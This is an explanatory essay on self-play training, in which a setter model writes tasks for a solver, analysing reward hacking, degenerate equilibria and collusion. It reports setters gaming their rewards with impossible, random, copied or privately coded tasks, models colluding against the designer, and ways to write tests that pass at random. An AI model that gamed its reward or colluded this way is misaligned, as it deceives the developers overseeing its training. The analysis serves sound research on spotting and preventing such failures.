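# Collusion and degenerate equilibria when one model sets tasks for another

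## What a task-setting model does, and what counts as failure

Developers increasingly train language models on problems that another model has written. One model, the setter, writes tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them and learns from the results. The two may be separate models, copies of one model, or a single model working under two prompts. Researchers use the term self-play for methods like this, in which models generate each other's training experience. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) traces the division of labour to work from 2017 and 2018 on simulated navigation and control, such as the "Alice and Bob" games in which one agent set goals for another. Researchers later applied it to language models, for instance in Absolute Zero (2025), where one model writes and solves its own programming tasks.

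The method is meant to supply practice problems that stay suited to the solver as it improves. But the setter is also trained, and its training rewards some measurable property of its tasks. A task can have that property without being useful to the solver.

### The training loop

One round of training runs as follows.

1. The setter writes a task, usually from a prompt that contains some context, such as earlier tasks or a theorem to work towards.
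2. The solver makes several separate attempts at the task, often eight or sixteen.
3. A verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. For programming tasks the verifier can simply run the code; for formal mathematics it can be Lean, a language whose compiler checks proofs.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both models, each according to its own reward.
5. The loop starts again with the changed models, so the solver now meets tasks from a setter that has adapted to it.

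In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. It produces an output and receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more probable. The model's policy is how it currently chooses outputs, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to possible texts. The solver's reward is 1 for an answer that the verifier accepts and 0 for any other. A task's solve rate, s, is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, so six accepted answers in eight attempts give s = 0.75.

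The setter's reward is harder to choose, because the verifier checks answers, not whether a task was worth setting. Many schemes base the reward on the solve rate s, the fraction of the solver's attempts that are correct. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common formula as 1 − s for any task that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all. A task with s = 0.25 then earns the setter 0.75, while tasks that the solver always or never gets right earn nothing or a penalty.

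The two ends are excluded because of how the solver learns. The most widely used training rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With two correct answers among eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the solver does not change. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with k correct answers in a group of G, the size of the update scales with √(k(G − k))/G. For groups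 of eight, this is 0.5 when four answers are correct, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when none or all are.

A solvable task can still teach the solver nothing in a given round if all its attempts get the same result. If the solver's true chance of success is p, this happens to a group of G attempts with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, or about two times in three when p is 5% and G is eight. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44%. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model of about one billion parameters, given a bare prompt, answered 0.08% of school arithmetic questions correctly. The paper calculates that 99.4% of the model's groups of eight would contain no correct answer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, enough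 for 80% of groups to provide some training signal.

### Why designers train a setter

The problems a developer most wants a model to solve often give no training signal. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task on which their starting model never produced a correct answer. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for varied answers and finer credit assignment all failed. Mixing easier examples into the training data worked, with no change to the algorithm. But somebody has to write those examples, and the right ones for a very hard problem may not be obvious.

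In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) had one model, the setter, write training questions for another, the solver. They collected mathematics problems that a three-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 128 attempts, then used half for training and the rest for testing. After training directly on the first half, the solver answered 9.6% of the test problems within 32 tries. Adding questions from a trained setter raised that figure by 9.3 percentage points. The setter began as a copy of the same model, so it had no special ability to solve the hard problems itself.

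Fixed problem sets also run out. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives the finite number of checkable benchmark problems as one reason for self-play. A setter that does not learn has a similar limit. When Bailey and colleagues froze their setter during a long run on Lean theorems, the supply of useful tasks shrank as the solver mastered what that setter could write. A frozen setter has the advantage that it cannot learn to exploit its reward, and training with this one still beat training without any setter. Over the whole run, though, it did worse than training with a trained setter, even one whose tasks had visibly degenerated.

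### Reward hacking and the six kinds of bad task

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward, the quantity that training measures, while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect examples from games in *AI Finds A Way*. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers rewarded an agent with the game's score, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20% more than human players. In a 2021 contest on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters for points and made no progress towards the amulet that wins the game.

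A setter can exploit its reward as the boat did, and its output is also another model's training data. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a good task must be valid, with a clear statement or code that runs, and the solver must sometimes succeed at it and sometimes fail. These requirements are not quite enough because, as *CompassPlay* notes, tasks with equal solve rates can differ in what the solver learns from them. Bad tasks come in six kinds.

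- Trivial tasks, which the solver nearly always gets right. In *The Token Games* (2026), a contest in which language models set each other programming puzzles, opponents solved 55.6% of all puzzles and 82.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- Impossible tasks, such as a maze with no path to the exit.
- Ambiguous or wrongly graded tasks. Pu and colleagues found setters writing Python programs whose printed output depends on an ordering that Python randomises between runs, so that no single answer is right.
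- Tasks that are convoluted without purpose. In one variant that Bailey and colleagues tested, more than 80% of the setter's theorems ended up with conclusions of the form "this or that or that", and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length.
- Copied tasks. One setter in *CompassPlay* saw an already proved theorem in its prompt, and by the 75th round 96% of its eligible conjectures were near-copies, many with only the names changed.
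- Privately coded tasks, which carry a signal that only a partner can read. The clearest example comes from image translation: Dharna and colleagues describe networks that turned aerial photographs into maps and back, and hid the photograph's details in the map as noise invisible to people.

*R-Diverse* (2026) describes subtler forms of copying, in which a setter returns to tasks from earlier rounds or keeps testing the same skill in new wording. A check for overlapping text within the current batch misses both.

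The solve rate, s, catches only some of these failures. It exposes trivial tasks, but an impossible task and a sound task with a wrong answer key can both have s = 0, so a reward that uses s alone can't distinguish them. Ambiguous tasks are worse, because they can pass for ideal ones. If a program prints two words in an order that varies from run to run, a solver that guesses the order will match the recorded output about half the time, and Bay and Yearick's formula gives the largest update when s is one half. The solve rate also doesn't distinguish a convoluted or copied theorem from a useful one of equal difficulty.

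However, wrong grading does not always stop a solver from learning. Using another model as judge, Sundaram and colleagues found that only 32.8% of the questions that had helped their solver came with a fully correct answer, while 63% were mathematically well posed. Their solver was stuck at a success rate near zero, and it seems to have benefited more from coherent questions of manageable difficulty than from reliable answers. The result may not apply to a solver that is already learning well.

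### Degenerate equilibria, collusion and training failures

A system can keep producing bad tasks for different reasons, which are easy to confuse because the solver's progress stalls in every case.

One possibility is that the game has settled into a degenerate equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the equilibrium is degenerate if the solver learns nothing useful there. Pu and colleagues produced an example with a solver that predicts the output of short Python programs. In some runs they used a self-consistency reward. The solver made sixteen attempts at each task, and the reward for each attempt was the fraction of the sixteen that gave the same answer, right or wrong. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that a related reward, majority voting, can reinforce answers that are consistent but incorrect. The same thing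 happened in Pu and colleagues' runs when the setter's tasks weren't filtered, and the attempts converged on shared wrong answers within roughly 200 steps. The solver's reward was near its maximum of 1, while its accuracy on validation problems fell from about 14% to below 1%.

The solver stays there because switching to the correct answer doesn't raise its reward. A single attempt that switches earns 1/16 instead of 1, and if all sixteen switched together, each would still earn 1. The setter has almost nothing to gain either. In one of these runs, its reward was one minus the solver's true accuracy, and that accuracy was already close to zero.

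In a training failure, by contrast, the game has a good equilibrium but the players never reach it. PAIRED, a method that trains a setter of simulated environments alongside two solvers, can fail this way. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proves that at PAIRED's equilibrium the setter produces the environments with the highest regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the score the solver obtained. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) explains why reinforcement learning has trouble getting the setter there. The setter receives its reward only after building a complete environment, which in the maze experiments means choosing values for more than 169 parameters, and the solvers keep changing in the meantime.

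Bailey and colleagues found a different training failure. A solver-training rule called CISPO made the solver's answers almost deterministic, so solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the setter gets no reward, and the setter stopped learning. When the researchers replaced CISPO with a simpler rule and left the rewards unchanged, the setter learned. This is good evidence that the fault lay in the training and not in the game, and the same swap is a useful test for anyone auditing a stalled system. If the equilibrium itself is degenerate, a better optimiser will probably just reach it sooner, and the designer has to change the rewards or the tasks that enter training.

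*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports a more precise definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. In a self-play scheme the victim is the designer, who pays for training and gets a solver that has not improved. In one PAIRED experiment, for instance, the setter appeared to make conditions easier for the solver whose success raised its own reward and harder for the other. Collusion can be stable, in which case it is also a degenerate equilibrium, but neither implies the other. In a zero-sum game between setter and solver, one player's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot benefit jointly, but the setter can still settle on impossible tasks.

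None of this requires intent. Training makes rewarded outputs more probable, whatever produced them, and Foxabbott and colleagues left both intention and secrecy out of their definition because the harm is the same without them. Models in self-play sometimes write text that reads like a plan; *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* quotes one about an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Such text is worth watching for, but much simpler programs collude without producing any. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) cites a 2020 simulation in which independent pricing algorithms learned to hold prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude. Something similar seems to have happened in real markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that German petrol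 stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, and that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

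## Working out the equilibria before training

A designer can find many degenerate equilibria on paper before any training. The designer first describes the game: the players, what each can choose and observe, who moves first, and what reward each receives. They then look for pairs of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and work out what the solver would learn under each pair. The game also includes the rules around the rewards, so changing those rules changes the game even if both reward formulas stay the same. In the scheme that Pu and colleagues describe, for instance, one such rule is a data gate, which filters proposed tasks and so determines which programs the solver trains on.

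Nobody can list every text a language model might produce, but a few representative tasks are still informative. If the reward is higher for a worthless task than for a useful one, adding more tasks to the list won't change that.

### Five tasks and five rewards

Suppose a setter can choose among five tasks. Each task has a solve rate, s, and a learning value, which is how much training on the task raises the solver's accuracy on the target problems (the real problems the designer cares about).

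- The trivial task has s = 1 and a learning value of 0.
- The useful task has s = 0.5 and a learning value of 0.10, or ten percentage points.
- The coin-flip task asks the solver to guess a random bit. It has s = 0.5 and a learning value of 0.
- The convoluted task buries a pointless question under needless conditions. The solver gets it right once in eight attempts, so s = 0.125, and learns nothing.
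- The impossible task has s = 0 and a learning value of 0.

The table shows what the setter earns for each task under five possible rewards. The "midpoint" reward is 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which equals 1 when s is 0.5 and falls linearly to 0 at s = 0 and s = 1.

| Task | s | 1 − s | 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, otherwise 0 | Midpoint | Measured learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
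| Useful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Coin-flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Convoluted | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Best for the setter** | trivial | impossible | convoluted | useful or coin-flip | useful |

Rewarding the setter with s produces trivial tasks, and rewarding it with 1 − s produces impossible ones. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions with a search tool, uses 1 − s, so it has to rule out impossible questions by some other means. Restricting the reward to partly solved tasks removes both extremes, but the setter then gets the highest reward from the hardest task that the solver occasionally gets right, which here is the convoluted one. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes its aim as tasks that "maximize learnability", but its reward, according to *CompassPlay*, is this restricted form of 1 − s.

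The midpoint reward comes from R-Zero, an earlier self-play method. It peaks at the solve rate where the solver's training updates are largest, but it doesn't distinguish the useful task from the coin-flip. It may not be an improvement in practice either. When *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) added it to Absolute Zero's training loop, final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

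To confirm that these choices are equilibria, the designer also has to check that the solver can't do better by responding differently. The solver earns 0 on the impossible task whatever it does, and averages 0.5 on the coin-flip whatever it guesses, so both choices are equilibria.

### Why the solve rate cannot identify a coin-flip

Like the Python programs with randomly ordered output, the coin-flip task has the same s as a useful task, so any reward computed from s alone must be the same for both. Rewarding a different value of s doesn't help. If the reward peaks at s = 0.3, the setter can replace the coin flip with a random event that the solver guesses correctly 30% of the time. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), which trains models to repair software, adds that many software tasks are hard for irrelevant reasons, such as needing specialist knowledge that the training data lacks.

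Over several rounds, the coin-flip earns more reward than the useful task. Suppose the solver trains on the useful task and its solve rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The midpoint reward for that task drops from 1 to 0.8, while the coin-flip still earns 1 because the solver can't get better at guessing a random bit. The same happens with any reward that peaks at a fixed solve rate, because learning moves a useful task away from the peak without moving a random one.

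The same difficulty appeared earlier in research on exploration, where it is called the noisy-TV problem. Some reinforcement-learning agents are rewarded for observations they fail to predict, which is meant to draw them towards unfamiliar places. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the failure to confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more experience can reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment. The coin-flip has only aleatoric uncertainty, but a solve rate of 0.5 is consistent with either kind.

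A setter for real software could quite easily build a task whose outcome is random. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model insert bugs into code repositories and then, under a different prompt, repair them. The bug-inserting role also supplied the tests used to judge the repairs. An appendix shows how a sufficiently capable setter could exploit this by writing a test that passes at random, with whatever probability earns it the most reward. If the designer requires tests to be deterministic, the setter can derive the "random" number from the text of the submitted code, so that the same code always gets the same result but different repairs still pass or fail arbitrarily. If the original code must pass, the setter can add an exception for it to the test. Fixing the tests in advance doesn't entirely prevent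 the exploit, because the setter can put the random failure into the program instead and scramble the code until the solver can't find it.

Wei and colleagues describe a second strategy, which works even when the setter has much less freedom. The setter can pick one narrow kind of task with an adjustable difficulty, such as multiplying long numbers, and add digits as the solver improves, which keeps the solve rate at the rewarded level indefinitely. The solver learns something at first, but it eventually stops improving at long multiplication and never practises anything else.

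Both arguments concern what an ideal setter would do, and Wei and colleagues' setter did not reach that ideal. Over 150 training steps, their solver improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They conclude that designers should not want this kind of self-play to reach equilibrium, and recommend keeping the setter close to its initial instructions and supplying it with varied real code. That seems right as long as the reward depends only on s, but it also means that a stronger setter or a longer run could undo a result that looks safe today.

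### How the number of attempts changes the answer

The table treats s as a known quantity, but in training the setter's reward depends on a small sample of attempts. Take the restricted 1 − s reward, and let p be the solver's true chance of success and G the number of attempts. The setter's expected reward is then

1 − p − (1 − p)ᴳ.

The last term is the chance that every attempt fails, in which case the setter gets no reward. With eight attempts, the convoluted task earns the setter 0.53 on average and the useful task 0.50, so the setter still chooses the convoluted task, as in the table. With four attempts, the solver fails every attempt at the convoluted task 59% of the time. The expected reward for that task drops to 0.29, below the 0.44 for both the useful task and the coin-flip.

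The formula peaks at p = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)), which is 0.37 for four attempts, 0.26 for eight and 0.17 for sixteen. Sampling more attempts therefore measures difficulty better but also pushes the setter towards harder tasks. Wei and colleagues use a version of this reward with added penalties that don't move the peak. They put the peak at around 0.2 for eight attempts, a little below the exact value of 0.26.

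### What a second measurement adds

In the table, a reward for measured learning favours the useful task only because the table assumes that the designer can measure learning on the target problems without error. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutoring models with a reward for how much a simulated student learned, and found that the reward favoured teaching over giving the answer only when learning was measured in certain ways. Similarly, if the designer of a task-setting scheme measured improvement on the practice task itself, a setter could earn a high reward with tasks whose answers the solver merely memorises.

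Comparing two solve rates takes less computation. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images using software tools. The setter's reward is the solver's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them. A task whose answer is a coin flip earns the setter nothing, because tools don't help the solver guess a random bit. The regret reward in PAIRED, which a later section covers, also relies on a difference between two scores.

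Yang and colleagues also worked out the equilibria of their game. In one of them, the solver always succeeds with tools and always fails without them. Both the solver and the setter then get their maximum reward, but the solver has nothing left to learn from because every attempt with tools gets the same result. This did not stop progress within three rounds of training in their experiments, where a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 36.6% to 43.7%, compared with 42.2% with R-Zero's reward. Anyone running the method for longer can use the analysis to recognize the problem, since the setter's reward would stay high while the solver's updates shrank to zero.

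### Opposed and shared interests

Whether the setter and solver can collude depends on how their rewards relate. If the solver earns s and the setter earns 1 − s, their rewards always add up to 1, as in a zero-sum game where one player's gain is the other's loss. They therefore have no reason to collude.

The danger in such a game is that the setter can get the whole total by setting an impossible task. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, training a setter only to lower the solver's score pushes it to build mazes whose goal is walled off.

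At the other extreme, a setter that earns s has the same interest as the solver. Both do best with trivial tasks, and both gain from any trick that raises the solve rate, such as hiding the answer in the question. An audit of such a scheme should therefore look for ways the players help each other, while an audit of a strictly opposed scheme can concentrate on impossible or unfair tasks.

Many practical schemes fall between the two, often because the designer has added a bonus to keep a zero-sum game from going wrong. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) began with a zero-sum game in which one model played both the setter, who wrote instructions, and the solver, who answered them. A separate reward model scored each answer, and the setter earned the negative of the average score. Some runs degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With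 one reward model, for example, the solver began answering most requests in Python, whether or not that made sense. They fixed this by having a frozen copy of the original model grade the quality of each exchange and adding the grade to both players' rewards. They report that training could run more or less indefinitely with this bonus.

However, that fix gives the players a new way to collude. Let R be the solver's ordinary reward and Q the quality grade, each between 0 and 1. The solver earns R + Q and the setter earns Q − R, so their total is 2Q and both can gain by raising Q. On an impossible task with R = 0 and Q = 0, both earn nothing. On an easy, neatly worded task with R = 0.9 and Q = 1, the solver earns 1.9 and the setter 0.1. Both earn more from the easy task, and both would also gain from any text that the grader overrates. The bonus replaces a known failure with a possible one,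 which may well be an improvement. But the designer now has to stop the players from exploiting the grader, which a strictly zero-sum game would not have required.

A bonus that only the setter can influence is safer in this respect. *J-Zero* (2026) rewards its setter for tasks that the solver handles badly and subtracts a penalty when many tasks resemble one another. It calls the game "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum". In *DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the setter looks at an image and writes one true statement about it and one slightly altered false one, and the solver has to tell them apart. The setter receives the negative of the solver's reward plus a bonus for making the two statements similar. Since the solver's answers can't change the similarity, the bonus doesn't affect which answers are best for the solver, and the equilibria are the same as those of a zero-sum game.

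Qiu and colleagues prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium, and take this as evidence that the method is stable. The proof falls well short of showing stability, because the game with reward 1 − s also has an equilibrium, in which the setter poses impossible tasks. In DUEL, the similarity bonus is largest when the two statements are identical. A solver that gives them the same answer is then right about one and wrong about the other, although no amount of skill could have told them apart. Unless some check removes such pairs, posing them looks like an attractive strategy for the setter. The method did improve results on several benchmarks, so training evidently did not settle on this strategy, but the existence proof does not explain why.

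A game may also have many equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game they all give each player the same reward, but *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) points out that they can differ widely in behaviour, so a learning algorithm in effect selects one of them. A designer who has found a good equilibrium on paper therefore still needs to know which bad ones exist.

### Babbling equilibria

Some setters attach a hint, a difficulty rating or an explanation to the task, and the solver can use or ignore it. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk, meaning that sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and commits nobody to anything.

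Suppose a sender knows whether a problem calls for algebra or geometry, each equally likely, and a receiver who doesn't know must pick a method. The sender can transmit one of two messages, A or B. Both players earn 1 if the receiver picks the right method and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, the sender transmits A for algebra and B for geometry, the receiver picks the method indicated, and both earn 1. Swapping the letters works equally well, since they have no meaning of their own.

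In another equilibrium, called a babbling equilibrium, the sender picks a letter at random, the receiver ignores it, and both average 0.5. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the receiver would ignore an informative letter and a random letter gives it no information to use. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT, that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. So a solver that ignores its setter's hints may be stuck in one rather than unable to understand the hints. Both models would earn more if they changed strategy together.

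If the sender instead earns 1 when the receiver picks the wrong method, any informative code would help the receiver and hurt the sender, so the sender would abandon it. Wolitzky gives the general result that in a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives each player the same payoff as babbling.

Between these extremes, the amount of information depends on how far the players' interests diverge. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this dependence. In a standard version of the model, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, here the difficulty of a task, with all values equally likely. The receiver chooses how much effort to spend and does best by matching the difficulty, but the sender does best when the receiver spends b more than that. If b = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "easy" for difficulties below 0.3 and "hard" for those above.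 The receiver responds with the average of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose task has difficulty 0.3 would like an effort of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by misreporting. As b grows, the "easy" range shrinks, and at b = 0.25 it vanishes and only the babbling equilibrium remains.

A designer who brings the two models' interests closer makes honest hints possible, but also makes private codes possible for the same reason. Wolitzky describes work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel showing that babbling and other less informative equilibria are ruled out if there is a small chance that the sender is simply honest and the receiver simply trusting, and if higher messages mean higher values. Unlike two networks trained from scratch, two copies of a pretrained language model probably start with something similar, because both already use the word "hard" in much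 the same way.

### Who commits first

Unlike in the games so far, one player in a leader–follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, commits to a strategy, and the other sees it before responding. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines the equilibrium as the leader's best strategy given that the follower will respond as well as it can. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes several training methods as games of this kind, including one in which a language model leads and the reward model that scores it follows.

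Commitment can change the outcome of the five-task game. The setter's reward is again the restricted 1 − s, but the solver can now decline a task, in which case both players earn nothing. If the setter moves first, it poses the convoluted task. The solver expects 0.125 from trying and 0 from declining, so it tries, and the setter earns 0.875. If the solver can instead commit in advance to declining every task with a solve rate below 0.25, the convoluted task earns the setter nothing. The setter's best options are then the useful task and the coin-flip, at 0.5 each, and the solver's reward rises from 0.125 to 0.5. Without the commitment, the solver's threat to decline would not be credible, because it would lose by carrying it out. A designer can use a data gate to make this commitment on the solver's behalf.

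A sender can gain from commitment as well, as an example from Wolitzky shows. The true state is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses 0, 1 or 2. The sender earns whatever number the receiver chooses. The receiver earns 1/3 for naming the state correctly, loses 1 for naming the wrong one and gets 0 for choosing 0, so it names a state only if it is at least 75% sure. Suppose the sender can commit to reporting 2 whenever the state is 2, and to reporting 2 a third of the time and 1 otherwise when the state is 1. A report of 2 is then correct 75% of the time, so the receiver is willing to act on it. The sender earns 2 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, for an average of 5/3. Without commitment, a sender in state 1 would report 2 every time because that earns more, and the receiver would no longer trust the report. The most the sender can then earn in equilibrium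 is 1.

The order of play doesn't matter in strictly opposed games if the players may randomise, because the minimax theorem guarantees each of them the same value whoever commits first. In other games the order needs to be stated, and it matters for proofs too. One argument in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* works only if a particular player moves second, and *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) has to name a leader before it can solve its version of a prover–verifier game.

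Real training loops rarely match either model exactly. Yang and colleagues, for instance, train the setter for a while against a fixed solver and then train the solver on the setter's tasks. Neither the setter nor the solver is bound by what it did in the previous round. The setter also optimises against the current solver, which may be fortunate, because under the midpoint reward a setter that anticipated the solver's future learning would choose the coin-flip from the start.

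### Validity, feasibility and coverage

Designers can also build the setter's objective from what good tasks have in common. *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to agents in simulated worlds. In one world, the agent had to move around a furnished room and bring a given colour, or two given colours side by side, into the centre of its view. If the room contained no suitable pair, the agent sometimes had to carry one object to another. The setter chose the colours, and most of the combinations it could choose were impossible in that room.

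They set three requirements.

- Validity: some possible solver could achieve the goal with a probability above zero. This doesn't depend on how good the current solver is.
- Feasibility: the probability, from 0 to 1, that the current solver achieves the goal. It changes as the solver learns.
- Coverage: the setter's goals vary widely, which Racanière and colleagues measure by the entropy of the distribution it draws them from.

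Each requirement became a term in the setter's training objective. For validity, training made the setter more likely to propose goals that the solver had reached, including ones it reached by accident while attempting something else. For feasibility, a third network, the judge, learned to predict the solver's success. The setter received a randomly chosen success rate as input and had to produce a goal for which the judge predicted that rate. The coverage term rewarded entropy directly. The setter had no incentive to make tasks as hard as possible, or to keep them at one success rate, because it was trained to produce tasks across the whole range from easy to hard.

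Racanière and colleagues then removed the terms in turn. Leaving out any one of the three made the solver substantially worse on pairs of colours. Easier settings did not need all three. Several subsets were enough for single colours, and the feasibility term only made results more consistent in a grid world where the agent combined objects. The setter's goals narrowed without the coverage term. With coverage alone, the goals were extremely varied, but the solver could not achieve most of them. Each condition had only three runs, though the differences on the hardest task were large.

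The terms did not rule out every shortcut. In the grid world, Racanière and colleagues had to withhold the reward whenever the agent had not picked up an object, because the setter could otherwise settle on trivial goals. The coin-flip also meets all three requirements, because some solver can get it right, the current one does so half the time, and random questions come in endless variety. Racanière and colleagues recognised the general problem, noting that a self-driving car could find doing flips novel and challenging without benefiting from learning them. Where they knew which goals they ultimately wanted, they added a fourth term that drew the setter's goals towards those.

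## Rewarding the setter by the solver's success rate

Setters in language-model self-play usually have a simpler reward than the one Racanière and colleagues designed, based mainly on how well the solver does. Three methods from 2025 use such rewards, and they favour quite different tasks.

### Three reward rules

*Absolute Zero* uses the restricted 1 − s reward from the previous section and estimates s from eight attempts at each task. Badly formatted output receives a penalty of 1. For the setter, this includes any program that fails the validity checks described below, so an invalid task is worse for the setter than an impossible one.

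*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. The mathematics tasks have no answer key, so the solver makes four attempts and the most common answer counts as correct. The setter earns 1 if the attempts partly agree, and 0 if all four agree or all four differ. For programming, the setter also writes five tests. The solver earns the fraction of tests that its program passes, and the setter earns 1 if the program passes some but not all.

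The third method is the zero-sum form of Language Self-Play, in which the setter earns the negative of the solver's average score. The table treats each score as 0 or 1, so this average is s. In the mathematics column, s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, and in the programming column it is the share of tests passed. To make the columns comparable, the table uses eight attempts or eight tests throughout.

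| s | *Absolute Zero* | Chen and colleagues, mathematics | Chen and colleagues, programming | Kuba and colleagues, zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0 | 1 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | −0.875 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Apart from the zero-sum rule, these rules exclude both extremes, though they don't aim at the same difficulty. Take the mathematics rule with its actual four attempts, and suppose that wrong answers never coincide. The setter then earns 1 only when exactly two or three attempts are right. If p is the solver's true chance of success, that happens with probability

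6p²(1 − p)² + 4p³(1 − p),

which peaks at p = 0.63. The corresponding peak for Absolute Zero's rule with eight attempts is 0.26, so its setter should end up writing considerably harder tasks.

The programming rule has a different weakness, because it counts passed tests rather than successful attempts. A setter that writes four correct tests and one wrong one earns the full reward whenever the solver writes a correct program, since that program passes 80% of the tests. The solver can't pass more tests without learning to satisfy the wrong one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no safeguard to ensure questions are reasonable.

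### Why partly solved tasks carry the most signal

The usual argument for middling difficulty is based on the variance of the solver's reward. A reward that is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise has a variance of s(1 − s). This is 0 when s is 0 or 1, is about 0.11 when s = 0.125, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when s = 0.5.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call this quantity learnability and connect it to the solver's progress. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the expected reward fastest. A small update along the gradient raises the expected reward by roughly the learning rate times the gradient's squared length. They then prove that this squared length is at most s(1 − s) times a measure of how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters. The proof assumes that this sensitivity is uncorrelated with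 how well the outputs score.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on improvement, so the improvement must be small when s is close to 0 or 1, but could be large or nil at s = 0.5. Foster and colleagues say in their abstract that the theory proves their method maximises expected improvement, but an upper bound cannot show that.

The bound also depends on the training rule. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels s(1 − s) out of the bound. In Bay and Yearick's formula, the size of the update still shrinks as s approaches 0 or 1, but more slowly than the variance. At s = 0.125, the update is 66% of its maximum and the variance is 44% of its maximum.

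To test the idea, Foster and colleagues selected from existing problems instead of generating new ones. At each step they usually drew four times as many questions as they needed, had the model attempt each one eight times, and trained on those with the highest s(1 − s). They first trained a one-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Final test accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 19.1% for ordinary training, and the model reached the ordinary run's best score in 2.5 times fewer steps. The extra attempts made each step about 27% slower, but the method still saved most of the time that the reduction in steps would suggest. When they used GRPO instead of PPO, with a different model and a larger dataset, accuracy was 37.1% compared with 35.5%, and the speed-up was 1.5 times.

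These results are good evidence that middling difficulty helps when the questions are sound. They are weaker evidence about self-play, because no setter was searching for worthless questions with high variance. Even with sound questions, selection didn't always help. When Foster and colleagues tried a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, they found plenty of questions with high s(1 − s), but training on them barely improved the model.

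### Absolute Zero: programs as tasks

Every task in *Absolute Zero* involves a short Python program, an input and the program's output for that input. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing.

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Any input that works counts as correct.
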